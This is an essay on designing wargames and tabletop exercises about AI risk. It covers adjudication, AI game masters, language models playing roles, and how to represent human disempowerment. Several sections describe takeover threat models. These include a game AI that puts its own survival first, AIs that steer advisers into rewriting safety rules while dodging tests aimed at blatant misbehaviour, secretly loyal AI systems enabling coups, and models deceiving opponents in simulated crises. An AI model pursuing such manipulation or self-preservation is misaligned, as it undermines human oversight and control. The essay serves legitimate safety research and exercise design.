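One remedy is to have the rules determine more of the results. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* criticizes *The Endgame* for letting teams simply declare that they were releasing a new model or launching a cyberattack, and for leaving players unsure what the game master would permit. It proposes limiting teams' actions with five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital.

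This would make a game fairer and quicker, because everyone could see what a team can afford. But resources mainly determine whether a team can attempt something. If a data centre costs five units of capital, anyone can check whether OpenAI has them, and the facilitator doesn't need to make a judgement. But nobody could work out from the price of a coup whether soldiers would obey the new government.

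Hanley (2017) recounts in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* that Prussian officers tried to write rigid rules for calculating the outcome of engagements. When wargaming spread to other countries after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, looser methods that relied on the game director's judgement became more popular. The Prussians could compare their rules with real battles, but a designer who writes a fixed rule for how much a year of safety research reduces risk is still guessing, and that guess affects every session instead of one.

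Even so, a fixed guess is easier to correct than an improvised one. Anyone who knows that a game sets the safety of a delayed system at 2/3 can object to the number or run the game again with 5/6, which isn't possible when a facilitator made the ruling in 75 seconds and has since forgotten it. *Intelligence Rising* moved somewhat toward fixed rules in 2023, when its designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern frontier AI.

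### Outside adjudicators

Some wargames use a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to rule on the results. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a white cell can help when a game needs objectivity or when players might distrust the facilitator. It could include a chip specialist and a former congressional aide, neither of whom designed the game or has a theory about AI races to defend.

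Using several adjudicators could also show how uncertain a ruling is. Suppose three of them separately estimate the chance that export controls will delay China by two years, and their answers are 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The facilitator can roll dice at the average, 50 per cent, and continue the game as usual, but anyone reading the record can see that the experts disagreed widely about the effect of export controls. A single facilitator's estimate of 50 per cent would have hidden that disagreement.

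The drawback of using many adjudicators is the time it takes. Large wargames that do this can last for days and take months or longer to prepare, and a group that argues about each ruling will be slower than one person. Outsiders can also still be dominant players even if they did not design the game. If the organisers recruit them through the facilitators' professional networks, they may well share the facilitators' blind spots.

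Outsiders might be more useful as players. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the former aide could play the leader of the Senate and bargain over the bill, instead of estimating its chance of passing. Green's experiments suggest that acting out the dispute would give a more reliable answer than imagining it.

### AI game masters

A language model can rule on more actions than a person can, and much faster. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, has built a game for a retreat, with an AI making all the rulings. Five teams play the United States, China, two AI companies and a coalition of Europe and its allies. In each of six rounds, every team secretly submits one to three actions in ordinary language. The AI considers all the actions together, describes what happens, and updates each team's four scores, which only that team can see.

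This relieves the worst of the time pressure. Fifteen actions at once would overwhelm most facilitators, but the AI can account for how each one affects the others. It also gives every team private feedback, whereas a human facilitator would have to go from room to room to do so.

According to the game's rules, there are "no dice" and "no luck", and outcomes depend on strategy and negotiation. This is less rigorous than it sounds, because nobody knows whether a given strategy would work in 2028. A language model meant to reward the better strategy therefore rewards the one it rates as more convincing. Dice would show players that the result could have gone the other way. Some luck remains without dice, since language models can give different answers to the same question, but players don't see it.

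The designers' views still enter the game through its rules, which state as a key principle that aggressive moves create backlash and cooperation creates vulnerability. If the AI game master follows this principle, a team that launches a cyberattack will suffer for it, and the session will seem to confirm that aggression backfires. Another difficulty is that the teams include a leading company modelled on OpenAI and a safety-focused one modelled on Anthropic. If the game master is a model from either company, it rules on fictional versions of its own developer and that developer's rival.

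Some military gamers doubt that technology solves the underlying problem. Staff of the US Naval War College argued on the defence website War on the Rocks that adding technology to a wargame does not necessarily make the analysis more rigorous, although it has other benefits. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* concludes that games meant to discover something new will still need human adjudicators, with better tools to help them.

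Researchers could save the teams' actions from a round and have an AI game master rule on them a hundred times, which no human could do. They could then change one action and repeat the process. If a good outcome follows in 60 of the first hundred runs and 40 of the second, the change lowered the chance of a good outcome by about 20 percentage points under that model's rulings. Running the same test with models from different companies, or with instructions based on different theories, would show which effects depend on the choice of model or instructions. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence than it looks, since they have learned from much of the same writing about AI, including the scenarios on which these games are based.

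## How the AI itself is played

An AI game master determines the outcomes of everyone's actions, but designers must also decide how to represent the AI in the story. The three families of exercise do this very differently.

| Exercise | What the AI is | Who decides what it does | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | A technology that teams acquire | The team that owns it, until a final roll for safety | Players never find out |
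| RAND, Robot Insurgency | An event in the script | RAND's staff, before the session | Unknown |
| AI Futures exercise | A character | A player | Dice decide |

### A technology that teams acquire

In *Intelligence Rising*, AI works for whoever develops it. Automated propaganda gives its owner soft power, and the AI never uses its persuasiveness against that owner. In the early structured version, Avin and colleagues had teams roll one die for each unit of talent on a project, and a success gave the team a new technology or product. So every advance except the last makes some group of humans stronger.

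The last advance can be AGI, which has its own goals, but nobody plays the AGI. The final roll for safety decides the ending, and the facilitator narrates it. Players can't question an AI they suspect of lying, bargain with it or try to shut it down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that humanity's survival depended on dice in virtually all the games that turned into races, and that everyone should find this unacceptable. Dice are a good way to make that point about racing, but they don't show players what a misaligned AI might do.

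This treatment suits the years before such a system exists, when people still choose what to build and how to use it.

### An event in the script

By the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the rogue agents have begun taking over factories. They have no known motives and do not communicate. Smith and colleagues report that players had to guess at the AI's goals and psychology to decide on a response, and wanted to understand it better so they could communicate with it. Players also wanted to capture copies of the model to study, and to find out whether the attack was deliberate or accidental.

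The players could not have worked out the agents' motives, because the scenario doesn't contain any. That may be realistic for the first week of such a crisis, and RAND learned from it that officials would want experts on the psychology of AI systems. But the players had no way to test their theories. If a person had played the agents, that person could have accepted or refused a truce, or moved the agents elsewhere when the players cut off a data centre.

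The script also determined how strong the AI was. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far, but RAND's staff had decided how far the agents would spread. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because the risk could be very large, although its form is unclear. The players' pessimism was reasonable given the scenario, but it is weak evidence of how far real agents would spread.

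### A character with a player

Adler began his part by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, he wrote in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. The AI Futures team believes nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the game leaves to chance whether the first powerful AI shares human values.

The roll went badly for the humans. The player's AI character wasn't evil, but it was to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. In each half-hour round, it became more capable, including at training even more powerful systems.

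This gives a player more to work with than an instruction to be evil. An AI that wants to survive may have little reason to attack people who leave it running, unless it expects them to change their minds. The other players can therefore influence it, but threatening to shut it down might provoke the attack they fear. The AI also takes a risk by training a more powerful successor, because the successor might replace it and want something else.

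When a die roll decides whether the AI is misaligned, the odds the designers choose affect how often it takes over. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over in 60 per cent of the sessions in which it appears, and an aligned one never does. If four of the die's six faces give a misaligned AI, takeovers will happen in 40 per cent of all sessions. With two faces, the figure falls to 20 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is more informative than either total because it depends on how people deal with the AI they get, although it also depends on the facilitator's rulings.

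### What a human player misses

Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence would devise. He had to think of them alone within half-hour rounds, while a real system could run many copies of itself and give each a different plan to work out. If the humans contain the AI in a session, it may be because the person playing it ran out of ideas.

A win for the AI is more informative than a loss, because if one person can think of a successful plan during a game, a smarter system presumably could too. But the plan also has to work in the real world, and the session shows only that the facilitator believed it would.

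Designers can make up for some of the AI player's limits by letting that player read the other teams' private messages, move after everyone else, or take back a move that went wrong. These privileges would simulate good spying, fast thinking and accurate prediction, but they would not give the player ideas that no human would have.

A reader of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, since a crowd can do far more thinking than the few people in each human role. A crowd would come up with more plans than one person, but it might not be much cleverer than its best members. In 1999, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won an online game against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move.

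### What a facilitator may grant

A facilitator can make the opposite mistake and give the AI powers that no real system would have. Suppose the AI player announces that the AI has persuaded a senator to block a bill. If someone playing a lobbyist tried this, the facilitator could ask for the argument and judge it. But nobody in the room can produce a superhumanly persuasive argument, so the facilitator has to decide whether one exists. A facilitator who thinks a clever enough AI can talk anyone into anything will let the move succeed.

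Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty, because nobody can list the weaknesses that only a superhuman hacker would find. Physical projects are easier to judge. If the AI player wants a thousand robot factories by next month, someone at the table can ask where the steel and electricity will come from.

The two mistakes can cancel out and make the result look realistic. In an invented example, a real system finds a promising takeover plan 90 per cent of the time and a quarter of such plans work, so the risk of a takeover is 22.5 per cent. In the game, the human player finds a plan only 30 per cent of the time, but the facilitator lets 80 per cent of plans work, so the risk is 24 per cent. The overall risk in the game is almost right, but players will leave thinking that defences rarely stop an AI that has a plan, when the real defences in this example stop three plans out of four.

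Fixed rules could limit what the facilitator grants. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes that AI players start as little more than spectators and gain abilities as companies build better models, which could include cyberattacks, persuasion, and control of money or military units. By about "Tier 6", the AI would be virtually unstoppable, and its current abilities would probably be secret. Such a game could test whether people act in time when they can't see how strong the AI is, but not whether they could stop a Tier 6 system, because the rules make it virtually unstoppable.

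The rules should also make clear what the AI is. In the preview of *The Endgame*, three people played a faction called "The AI", and some players were unsure whether it was a superintelligence or a group of humans misusing powerful models. This affects what the other players should do, since police can arrest a group of humans.

### AI advisers and persuasion

The AIs won the "Optimal China" session, and persuasion was one of their main routes to influence. Once AI systems were good enough, every important player needed AI advisers to keep up with the others, and the AIs used conflicts between the humans to advance their own goals. The AIs could gain control this way early in the game, when they were very persuasive but not yet superhuman.

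Persuasion could also make a fairly safe AI dangerous. An AI that follows its developer's written rules and accepts correction is only as safe as those rules. If its advice influences the people who write them, they may gradually rewrite the rules to suit the AI's values, without the AI ever disobeying. The American companies' safety tests did not catch the problem because they were mostly designed to detect blatant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway.

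A participant in that session doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the game. The exercise can't show whether this is true. If the AI player has to persuade the president's player, the AI is only as persuasive as the person playing it. The facilitator could instead rule that the president is convinced, but that ruling reflects how persuasive the facilitator imagines the AI to be, and it takes the decision away from the president's player.

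Acting out the conversation probably makes the AI too weak. Players in a game about AI risk know that the AI may be misaligned, and they can see who is playing it. A real president whose assistant had given excellent advice every day for two years would have much less reason to be suspicious.

A facilitator could reduce that suspicion by giving the president's player written advice from both the AI player and an independent expert, without revealing which is which. If the president follows the AI player's advice as often as the expert's, even when that advice serves the AI's goals, then ordinary human skill is enough to mislead someone in that position, and a more persuasive system would presumably do at least as well.

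### One AI or thousands

Copies of the same AI model can pursue different goals if their system prompts differ. The AI player in "Optimal China" accounted for this, and AIs with different instructions frequently came into conflict.

Someone who read about the session thought it still had too few AIs. They expected most of a system's goals to come from its instructions, so there would be thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals, and a game with one to four factions would leave out nearly all of them.

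The reply was that computing power is very unevenly distributed. All the AI copies that a leading company runs for itself have essentially the same instructions, and in this session a handful of these groups of copies controlled most of the world's computing power and money. The story also included thousands of smaller AIs, which could cause trouble or raise the alarm but had little power.

The right number of factions may depend on what the game is about. A few large factions are a fair approximation of a struggle for control, but small ones could matter a great deal if the large ones are planning something in secret. Suppose each faction that learns of a takeover plan has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The plan stays secret 90 per cent of the time if one faction knows, 66 per cent if four do (0.9⁴), and 12 per cent if 20 do (0.9²⁰).

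That calculation assumes that the factions decide independently. Copies of one model might all make the same choice, and then 20 of them could keep a secret as well as one. Nobody knows how similarly such copies would act when their instructions conflict, and a game with a single AI player can't help answer that. The player knows every faction's plans and settles their disputes alone, much like the people in Green and Armstrong's experiments who imagined both sides of a conflict and did hardly better than guessing. If separate players with private goals ran the two or three largest AIs, they would at least have to negotiate.

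### Language models in human roles

Exercises with more roles need more players, and language models could play some of the roles. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program that lets models, people or both carry out every stage of a wargame, from preparing the scenario to analysing the results. One of its test cases was a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which people played alongside or against simulated characters. The CIA ran that project with In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

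These systems show that models can take part, but to find out whether models decide as people do, researchers have to give both the same game. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same game to 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The game was about a fictional 2026 crisis near Taiwan between an American aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. Teams advised the president. In the first move, they recommended when the Americans should fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had set the weapon to fire automatically and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties, and they recommended a response. In the models' version, one model wrote the discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then stated the team's choices. The researchers ran 80 such games for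 each set of instructions.

GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. The researchers counted two rates as similar if they found no statistically significant difference between them, which is a loose standard with only 21 human teams. If half of those teams chose an action, the share of simulated teams choosing it would have to differ by roughly 24 percentage points to be significant.

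GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese vessels in more of its games than GPT-4 did, a difference of 23 percentage points. GPT-3.5 recommended firing more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

The results on personality are the most worrying for anyone who wants models to play characters. Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss the options, and called this a "farcical harmony". When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the teams' choices did not differ significantly. A model like that would probably have played the alarmed Chinese government in "Optimal China" much as it would play an ordinary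 one.

Both models are long out of date, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable ones to produce better discussions. Their set-up may also have made the harmony worse, because one model wrote every player's lines, with no information hidden from it and no other participant to disagree with it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models each play one leader. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

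The leaders played by the models did not get along implausibly well. Claude, for example, nearly always did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but usually went further than announced once it used nuclear weapons. The win counts in the table exclude the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
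|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into it.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when a scenario had a deadline. It crossed the nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline but was restrained in the others, where its opponents learned they could safely pressure it. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. But the pattern resembles the rush to deploy on the final turn of *Intelligence Rising*, and a designer should expect models, like people, to behave differently when they know the game is about to end.

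No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however small. Real leaders sometimes concede. In 1962, Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba, while Kennedy promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. If language models had played both men as they played these games, the crisis could not have ended that way.

Refusing to concede would be a serious flaw in an exercise about AI, where a treaty to pause development requires each government to give something up. If models played the governments and never conceded, human players would decide that treaties are hopeless. But the evidence that models would play this way is indirect. A leader who conceded in these games would have done so alone, with nothing guaranteed in return, whereas a treaty exchanges one concession for another. The games also had winners and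 losers, and people might refuse to back down too. No humans played the same scenarios for comparison, and Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

The newer models did at least consider their roles. One Claude, whose briefing described its leader as unpredictable, wrote about using that reputation to keep its opponent guessing. This shows that the briefing affected its reasoning, though not that a different briefing would have changed its decisions. The differences between models suggest that the choice of model could matter as much as the role instructions. If GPT-5.2 played China in one session and Gemini did in the next, China might seem to have changed character.

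*AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* describes a game in which each AI company's model plays that company. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. The companies compete for computing power, capital and influence, and a jury evaluates their behaviour and updates the world.

A model is not a good stand-in for the company that made it. Claude doesn't attend Anthropic's board meetings, and much of what it has read about the company comes from Anthropic's own public statements, so it may play the company as Anthropic describes itself. The designers could check for this by swapping roles. If "Anthropic" behaves very differently when Gemini plays it, the results depend on the model as well as on the company's situation.

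### The planned online exercise

The AI Futures Project's planned online exercise would use language models to play the other characters and would need no facilitator. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a 2025 post, the project said it was looking for a developer and expected the online version to look and feel very different from the in-person exercise but convey similar content. *Rehearsing the Future* describes a similar digital exercise, about an election crisis, that a smaller project has already built.

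The content will stay similar only if the simulated characters behave like the people they replace. To test this before launch, the project could have a model play an alarmed Chinese government in a hundred games and an ordinary one in another hundred, and count how often each accepts a pause. If the two counts are about the same, the role instructions aren't working. If both are near zero, the model may be as reluctant to concede as the models in the nuclear games.

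The project could also have models role-play the eight conflicts from Green's experiments and compare their results with those of his human groups. The outcomes have been public for decades, so a model might reproduce an outcome from its training data. Disputes that ended after the model was trained would make a fairer test.

Having a large audience wouldn't make up for a badly played character. Suppose the real Chinese government would have a 50 per cent chance of accepting a certain deal, but the model playing it accepts only 20 per cent of the time. A million sessions would measure the 20 per cent figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but it would still be 30 points too low. The sessions would be much better evidence about the human players, since a million people would have played the president or chief executive and faced the same decisions.

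The online version would also need something to play the AI. A language model could draft hundreds of plans in the time Adler had for one round, and the models in Payne's games readily deceived their opponents. But it would still be a present-day system imitating a far more capable one. Without a facilitator, a model might also have to decide whether the AI's plans succeed. If the same model did both jobs, it would be judging plans it had already found convincing enough to propose.

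One reader of the project's post urged the team to design for several players from the start, so that any mix of people and models could take part. This design would also provide the best check on the simulated characters. The project could have a person play China in some sessions and a model in others, keep everything else the same, and see whether the scenario turns out differently for the American players.

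## Whether a game built from human roles can show humans losing influence

A better AI player would not change how many decisions the human teams make. In *Intelligence Rising*, four teams take two policy actions each turn, so the record shows eight human decisions in the first turn and eight in the last, even if AI systems took over nine-tenths of the work of government in between.

Humans can lose games built from human roles, although critics sometimes claim that they always win. The stronger objection is that the format is part of the reason human choices look decisive. It fixes how often humans decide, how long they have and when the story ends, and an AI transition might change all of these. Every role gets a turn, so even a powerless president's orders look like possible causes of the ending. Events wait until the players have finished talking, so nobody loses influence by being slow.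 Play also usually stops around the point where AI becomes more capable than its developers, which leaves out the years when humans might have the least say.

The designers of *Intelligence Rising* dropped actors that had few actions and little effect. If presidents also had little effect by the last turn, the same standard would exclude them, but removing a game's main characters near the end would be difficult.

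### A world that players recognise

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the designers of *Intelligence Rising* sped up AI progress partly to keep the geopolitics recognisable. This makes sense in a four-hour game because players who know something about today's United States and China would be lost in the world of 2060. But in a slow transition, AI would have decades to change ministries, armies and newspapers before it surpassed everyone. In the fast version, AI surpasses everyone while those institutions still work much as they do now, with people in charge.

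RAND keeps the world familiar by setting its games only 12 to 18 months ahead and having players assume that little else has changed. Smith and colleagues explain that, because AI is improving so quickly, people want to know what a crisis could look like soon. The assumption becomes harder to accept in the second turn of Robot Insurgency, when rogue agents are spreading worldwide but the committee meets just as it did the week before.

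Players also steer the game back towards a familiar world. In *Intelligence Rising*, they often resisted a future in which one company becomes rich enough to dominate. Avin and colleagues cite DeWeerd's finding that readers tended to reject any prediction that didn't match their own but accepted the same events once they had happened. So players' sense of what is realistic is a poor test of a scenario in which humans lose control.

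Avin and colleagues tried to make play less conventional by telling players that about one in ten of their actions should be something they think has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. A president might then do something surprising, but it would still be a human leader's decision.

### Influence that drains away and influence that a few people seize

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of society without anyone taking it from them. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A company replaces its analysts because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets an AI draft its rules because the drafts are good. Anyone who refuses to use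 AI falls behind and is replaced by someone who uses it. The offices can remain, with a minister still signing whatever the AI recommends.

The British monarchy lost most of its influence but kept its formal powers. Every act of Parliament still needs royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. In a game about modern Britain, a player cast as the king would have a veto over every law. If the facilitator let the player use it, the king would look like the most powerful person in the country.

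Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* about the opposite process, in which a few people use AI to gain extreme power. The leader of a coup has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, and a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. Suppose a coup needs ten officials, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. All ten cooperate in about 3 per cent of cases (0.7¹⁰). If obedient AI systems replace eight of them, the remaining two both cooperate in 49 per cent of cases.

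*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways one country, company or person could pull far ahead of the rest. A successful cyberattack on an automated army could disarm its owner and give the attacker control of it. If growth speeds up as economies get larger, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone is on the same growth path.

To see how much this matters, let each economy grow at a rate proportional to its own size, Y:

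**dY/dt = 0.05Y², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.05Y₀t)**

Here t is the time in years and Y₀ is the starting size. An economy of size 1 starts out growing by 5 per cent a year. Country A starts at 1.1 and country B at 1.

| Year | Country B | Country A | A's size relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 4 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

With ordinary exponential growth, A would stay 10 per cent ahead forever. No real economy could follow this formula for long, since A's size becomes infinite soon after year 18. But the formula shows why the length of a game matters. Six two-year rounds would end in year 12, when A is about 30 per cent ahead and most players would call the contest close.

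### What a role can represent

A role-based game can represent a coup fairly well. Coups involve a small number of people who plan in secret and decide whether to trust one another, and players can do this in an afternoon. A facilitator could privately tell the person playing a company head that the army's AI systems will obey the company. The other players would then have to discover this and decide what to do.

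The cast has to include people who could refuse orders, such as a general, the head of a security agency and the engineer who maintains the systems. If one player runs the whole United States, nobody inside the government can resist that player, so the game starts with the concentrated power that a coup is supposed to produce. Designers could represent the argument about AI and coups by starting with several such officials and removing them as AI systems take over their jobs.

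*Intelligence Rising* already represents concentrated power, but its victory conditions count it as success. A company that ended the game with a safe AGI and control over every government would have won, although this is close to the outcome that Davidson and colleagues warn about. The final roll determines only whether the AI is safe, and the game leaves the question of whether its owner is safe to the discussion afterwards.

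Gradual loss is harder to represent because no single choice matters much. If a ministry hands 15 per cent of its remaining decisions to AI each year, officials still make 52 per cent of all decisions after four years, but only 20 per cent after ten. Skipping the handover in any one year would raise the final figure only to 23 per cent, so a player looking back would find no single mistake large enough to explain the result. A game that ended after four years would show officials still making most decisions.

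Humans may even have lost influence in a game without anyone noticing. The summary of the Cambridge game with three presidents gives the 2035 unemployment rate to one decimal place, but not how much of the governing the presidents still did. They might have been in full control or only signing what their AI systems drafted.

Designers could make gradual loss of influence visible by letting players choose how much to delegate. Each turn, a team could hand some of its tasks to AI in return for a higher budget, and the facilitator would count the tasks humans still did. Competition would push teams to delegate, since any team that refused would fall behind its rivals. The game could show whether players notice the loss, agree to stop, and keep the agreement. It couldn't show how fast the loss would happen in reality, because the designers choose the size of the reward.

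This would help with a dispute about the theory itself. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it down. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without much opposition, whereas Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. They might do so even before AI is very capable. The belief that AI is about to take over could set off a major conflict, just as a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

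Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition removes those who resist. The disagreement is then partly about whether opposition can spread before its leaders lose their positions. Role-play has some advantages for exploring this question, because players respond to one another and can surprise the designers.

The format makes resistance easier than it would be in reality. Players know the exercise is about AI, hold powerful positions, and have no other work to distract them. A real minister has a budget to pass and may never notice a gradual change. If players still hand over most of their decisions, that is fairly good evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' view. Resistance would be much weaker evidence for Jedlička's.

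### In defence of human roles

Games with human roles can end in human defeat, as "Optimal China" did. A person in the role of a cabinet secretary can evidently also imagine a government that has lost control of events, since RAND's economic games left players pessimistic about what governments could do. In nearly all of the 26 games that Shenk, Girven and colleagues reviewed, held between April 2025 and May 2026, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers. The overall finding was that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

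This answers the crude version of the objection more fully than the stronger one. Players in these games predicted that the government would be overwhelmed, but in the next turn the facilitator still asked the government what it wanted to do. Defeat by rogue agents also differs from the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It is an event that everyone at the table can see, so a game can show it without changing the roles.

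Another defence is that the decisions of the next few years may matter most. If humans are going to lose most of their influence by 2035, what they do in 2027 deserves more practice, and a game about 2027 can be useful without representing 2035. The early years also deserve attention if the loss is gradual. A ministry that delegated 15 per cent of its decisions last year could take them back because it still employs people who know how to make them, but in ten years those people may have retired.

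This is a good argument for running the exercises, but they aren't evidence that near-term decisions matter, because the designers chose to cover those years and gave people the power to decide in them. The game can help people who already believe the next few years are critical to prepare for them, but the record gives doubters no reason to change their minds.

A limited horizon is also legitimate if the designers state it, as RAND does. They should state what they assume about human control as well. In a report on Robot Insurgency, they could write that officials run the government throughout the scenario and that their orders reach the people who carry them out. If the designers found in later runs that officials could contain a rogue AI, readers would know that the finding applies to roughly the next 18 months, and only if those assumptions hold. The finding would not be enough to show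 that governments can steer the whole transition.

### Designs in which human control can fail

Designers could let human control vary between sessions, or within one, and see what difference it makes.

The simplest way to show humans losing influence is to let their roles lose actions. In the Warsaw game, AI company employees could no longer gain anything by striking once AGI arrived. Similarly, a president's team could begin with two policy actions per turn and lose one when AI systems run enough of its administration. The AI player would then decide what that part of the government does, while the president's player could still make speeches and sign documents.

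If the designers decide in advance that the president loses an action in the fourth turn, the loss itself is not a finding, but they can still learn from it by comparing versions of the game. In one version, no team ever loses actions. In another, every team loses one in the fourth turn, and in a third, a team loses actions only by delegating. If teams in the third version give away actions as fast as teams in the second lose them, ordinary incentives were enough to cause the loss, at least with those rewards. If they delegate up to the last safe point and stop, the loss is easier to avoid than Kulveit and colleagues fear, provided that people can see where that point is. A fourth version could hide that point to test whether teams still stop in time.

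Players with no actions get bored. They could join whoever is playing the AIs, since the people in that role usually need help.

Deadlines could also get shorter as AI speeds up events. In the session Adler joined, each half-hour round stood for a few months. Suppose developments that take 90 days in the first round take 3 days by the last. A real president would have one-thirtieth of the time to think, so the player's half hour would shrink to one minute. If the player didn't decide within that minute, the AI adviser's recommendation would take effect.

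Designers could test whether the lost time matters by giving some groups the full half hour for the same decision. If eight out of ten groups reject the recommendation with half an hour, but only two out of ten do with one minute, the shorter deadline has shifted much of the decision to the adviser. A minute is too short for any real cabinet decision, and a president could prepare for a fast crisis by deciding some things beforehand. Players should have that option too, since it might restore much of their influence.

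Refusing advice can hurt a player's chances even when there is plenty of time. Advisers are already important in some AI Futures sessions, and a designer could set the size of that disadvantage explicitly. For example, the adviser's plan might succeed 90 per cent of the time and the player's own plan 60 per cent, a gap of 30 percentage points. In other sessions, the gap could be 5 points or 50. Players would keep the formal right to refuse in every session, and the designers could see how large the gap has to be before players stop refusing.

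Counting how often players follow the advice would not be enough to show that they are losing influence, because players can follow good advice without losing any. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, 5 of which serve the AI's goals and harm the player's. One player accepts the 95 good ones and rejects the 5 bad ones. Another also rejects 5, but picks them at random. Both accept 95 recommendations, but only the first has kept their influence. The game therefore has to include bad recommendations, and somebody has to write them well enough that they are hard to spot.

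The most ambitious change would be for the facilitator to run two or three more rounds after a team safely deploys radically transformative AI, instead of announcing a winner. *Intelligence Rising* would then need a larger cast, with courts, voters and rival officials who might want to regain some power.

These extra rounds would address a gap in both theories of lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. An account of either outcome has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail, including when the AI does exactly what its operators want. A game that stops when someone wins cannot examine this. If play continues, the facilitator can ask the other human players to work together to reverse one of the winner's policies. They might take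 the winner to court, refuse to work or try to persuade its staff, and the attempt would show which of these options they still have.

Whether the attempt succeeds would depend heavily on the facilitator, who knows even less about the world after superhuman AI than about the years before it. Writing two sets of rules for the later rounds could reduce this problem. Courts and elections would keep much of their force under one set, while whoever controls the AI could ignore them under the other. Different groups would play the same opening without knowing which set comes later. An early choice that leaves people better off under both sets, such as refusing to let one office control every military AI system, would be worth taking seriously even though nobody knows which set is more realistic.

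## How to measure a role's leverage from recorded games

Comparing two versions of a game shows the effect of a change only if the groups that play them are otherwise alike, and we can't assume this of ordinary game records. Suppose a researcher collects hundreds of records and finds a good ending in 52 per cent of the games in which the president paused AI development, but in only 28 per cent of the rest. Pausing may not explain the difference of 24 percentage points, because the groups in which the president paused may have differed from the others in other ways.

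The same figures could come from games in which pausing had no effect on the ending. In this invented example, half of the groups are cautious and reach a good ending in 60 per cent of their games. The others reach one in 20 per cent, and pausing changes neither rate. Cautious groups pause in 80 per cent of their games and the others in 20 per cent, so four out of five games with a pause come from cautious groups. As a result, 52 per cent of games with a pause end well (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20), compared with 28 per cent of games without one (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20).

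Gruetzemacher and colleagues' impression that pauses often prevented catastrophes could have the same explanation. To rule it out, someone other than the players has to decide which presidents pause.

### Games as experiments

*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) proposed running wargames as experiments, with enough games to give other researchers large, replicable datasets. To measure a president's leverage this way, researchers would write two versions of one scenario that differ only in the president's actions or instructions. They would randomly assign groups to versions and, within each group, people to roles. They would define a good outcome before the first game and, after the last, compare how often each version reached it.

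The scenario, rules and roles have to stay the same across versions, but the other players' responses can vary because decision leverage includes them. If the president orders a pause, the company's player must be free to obey, lobby against it or carry on in secret.

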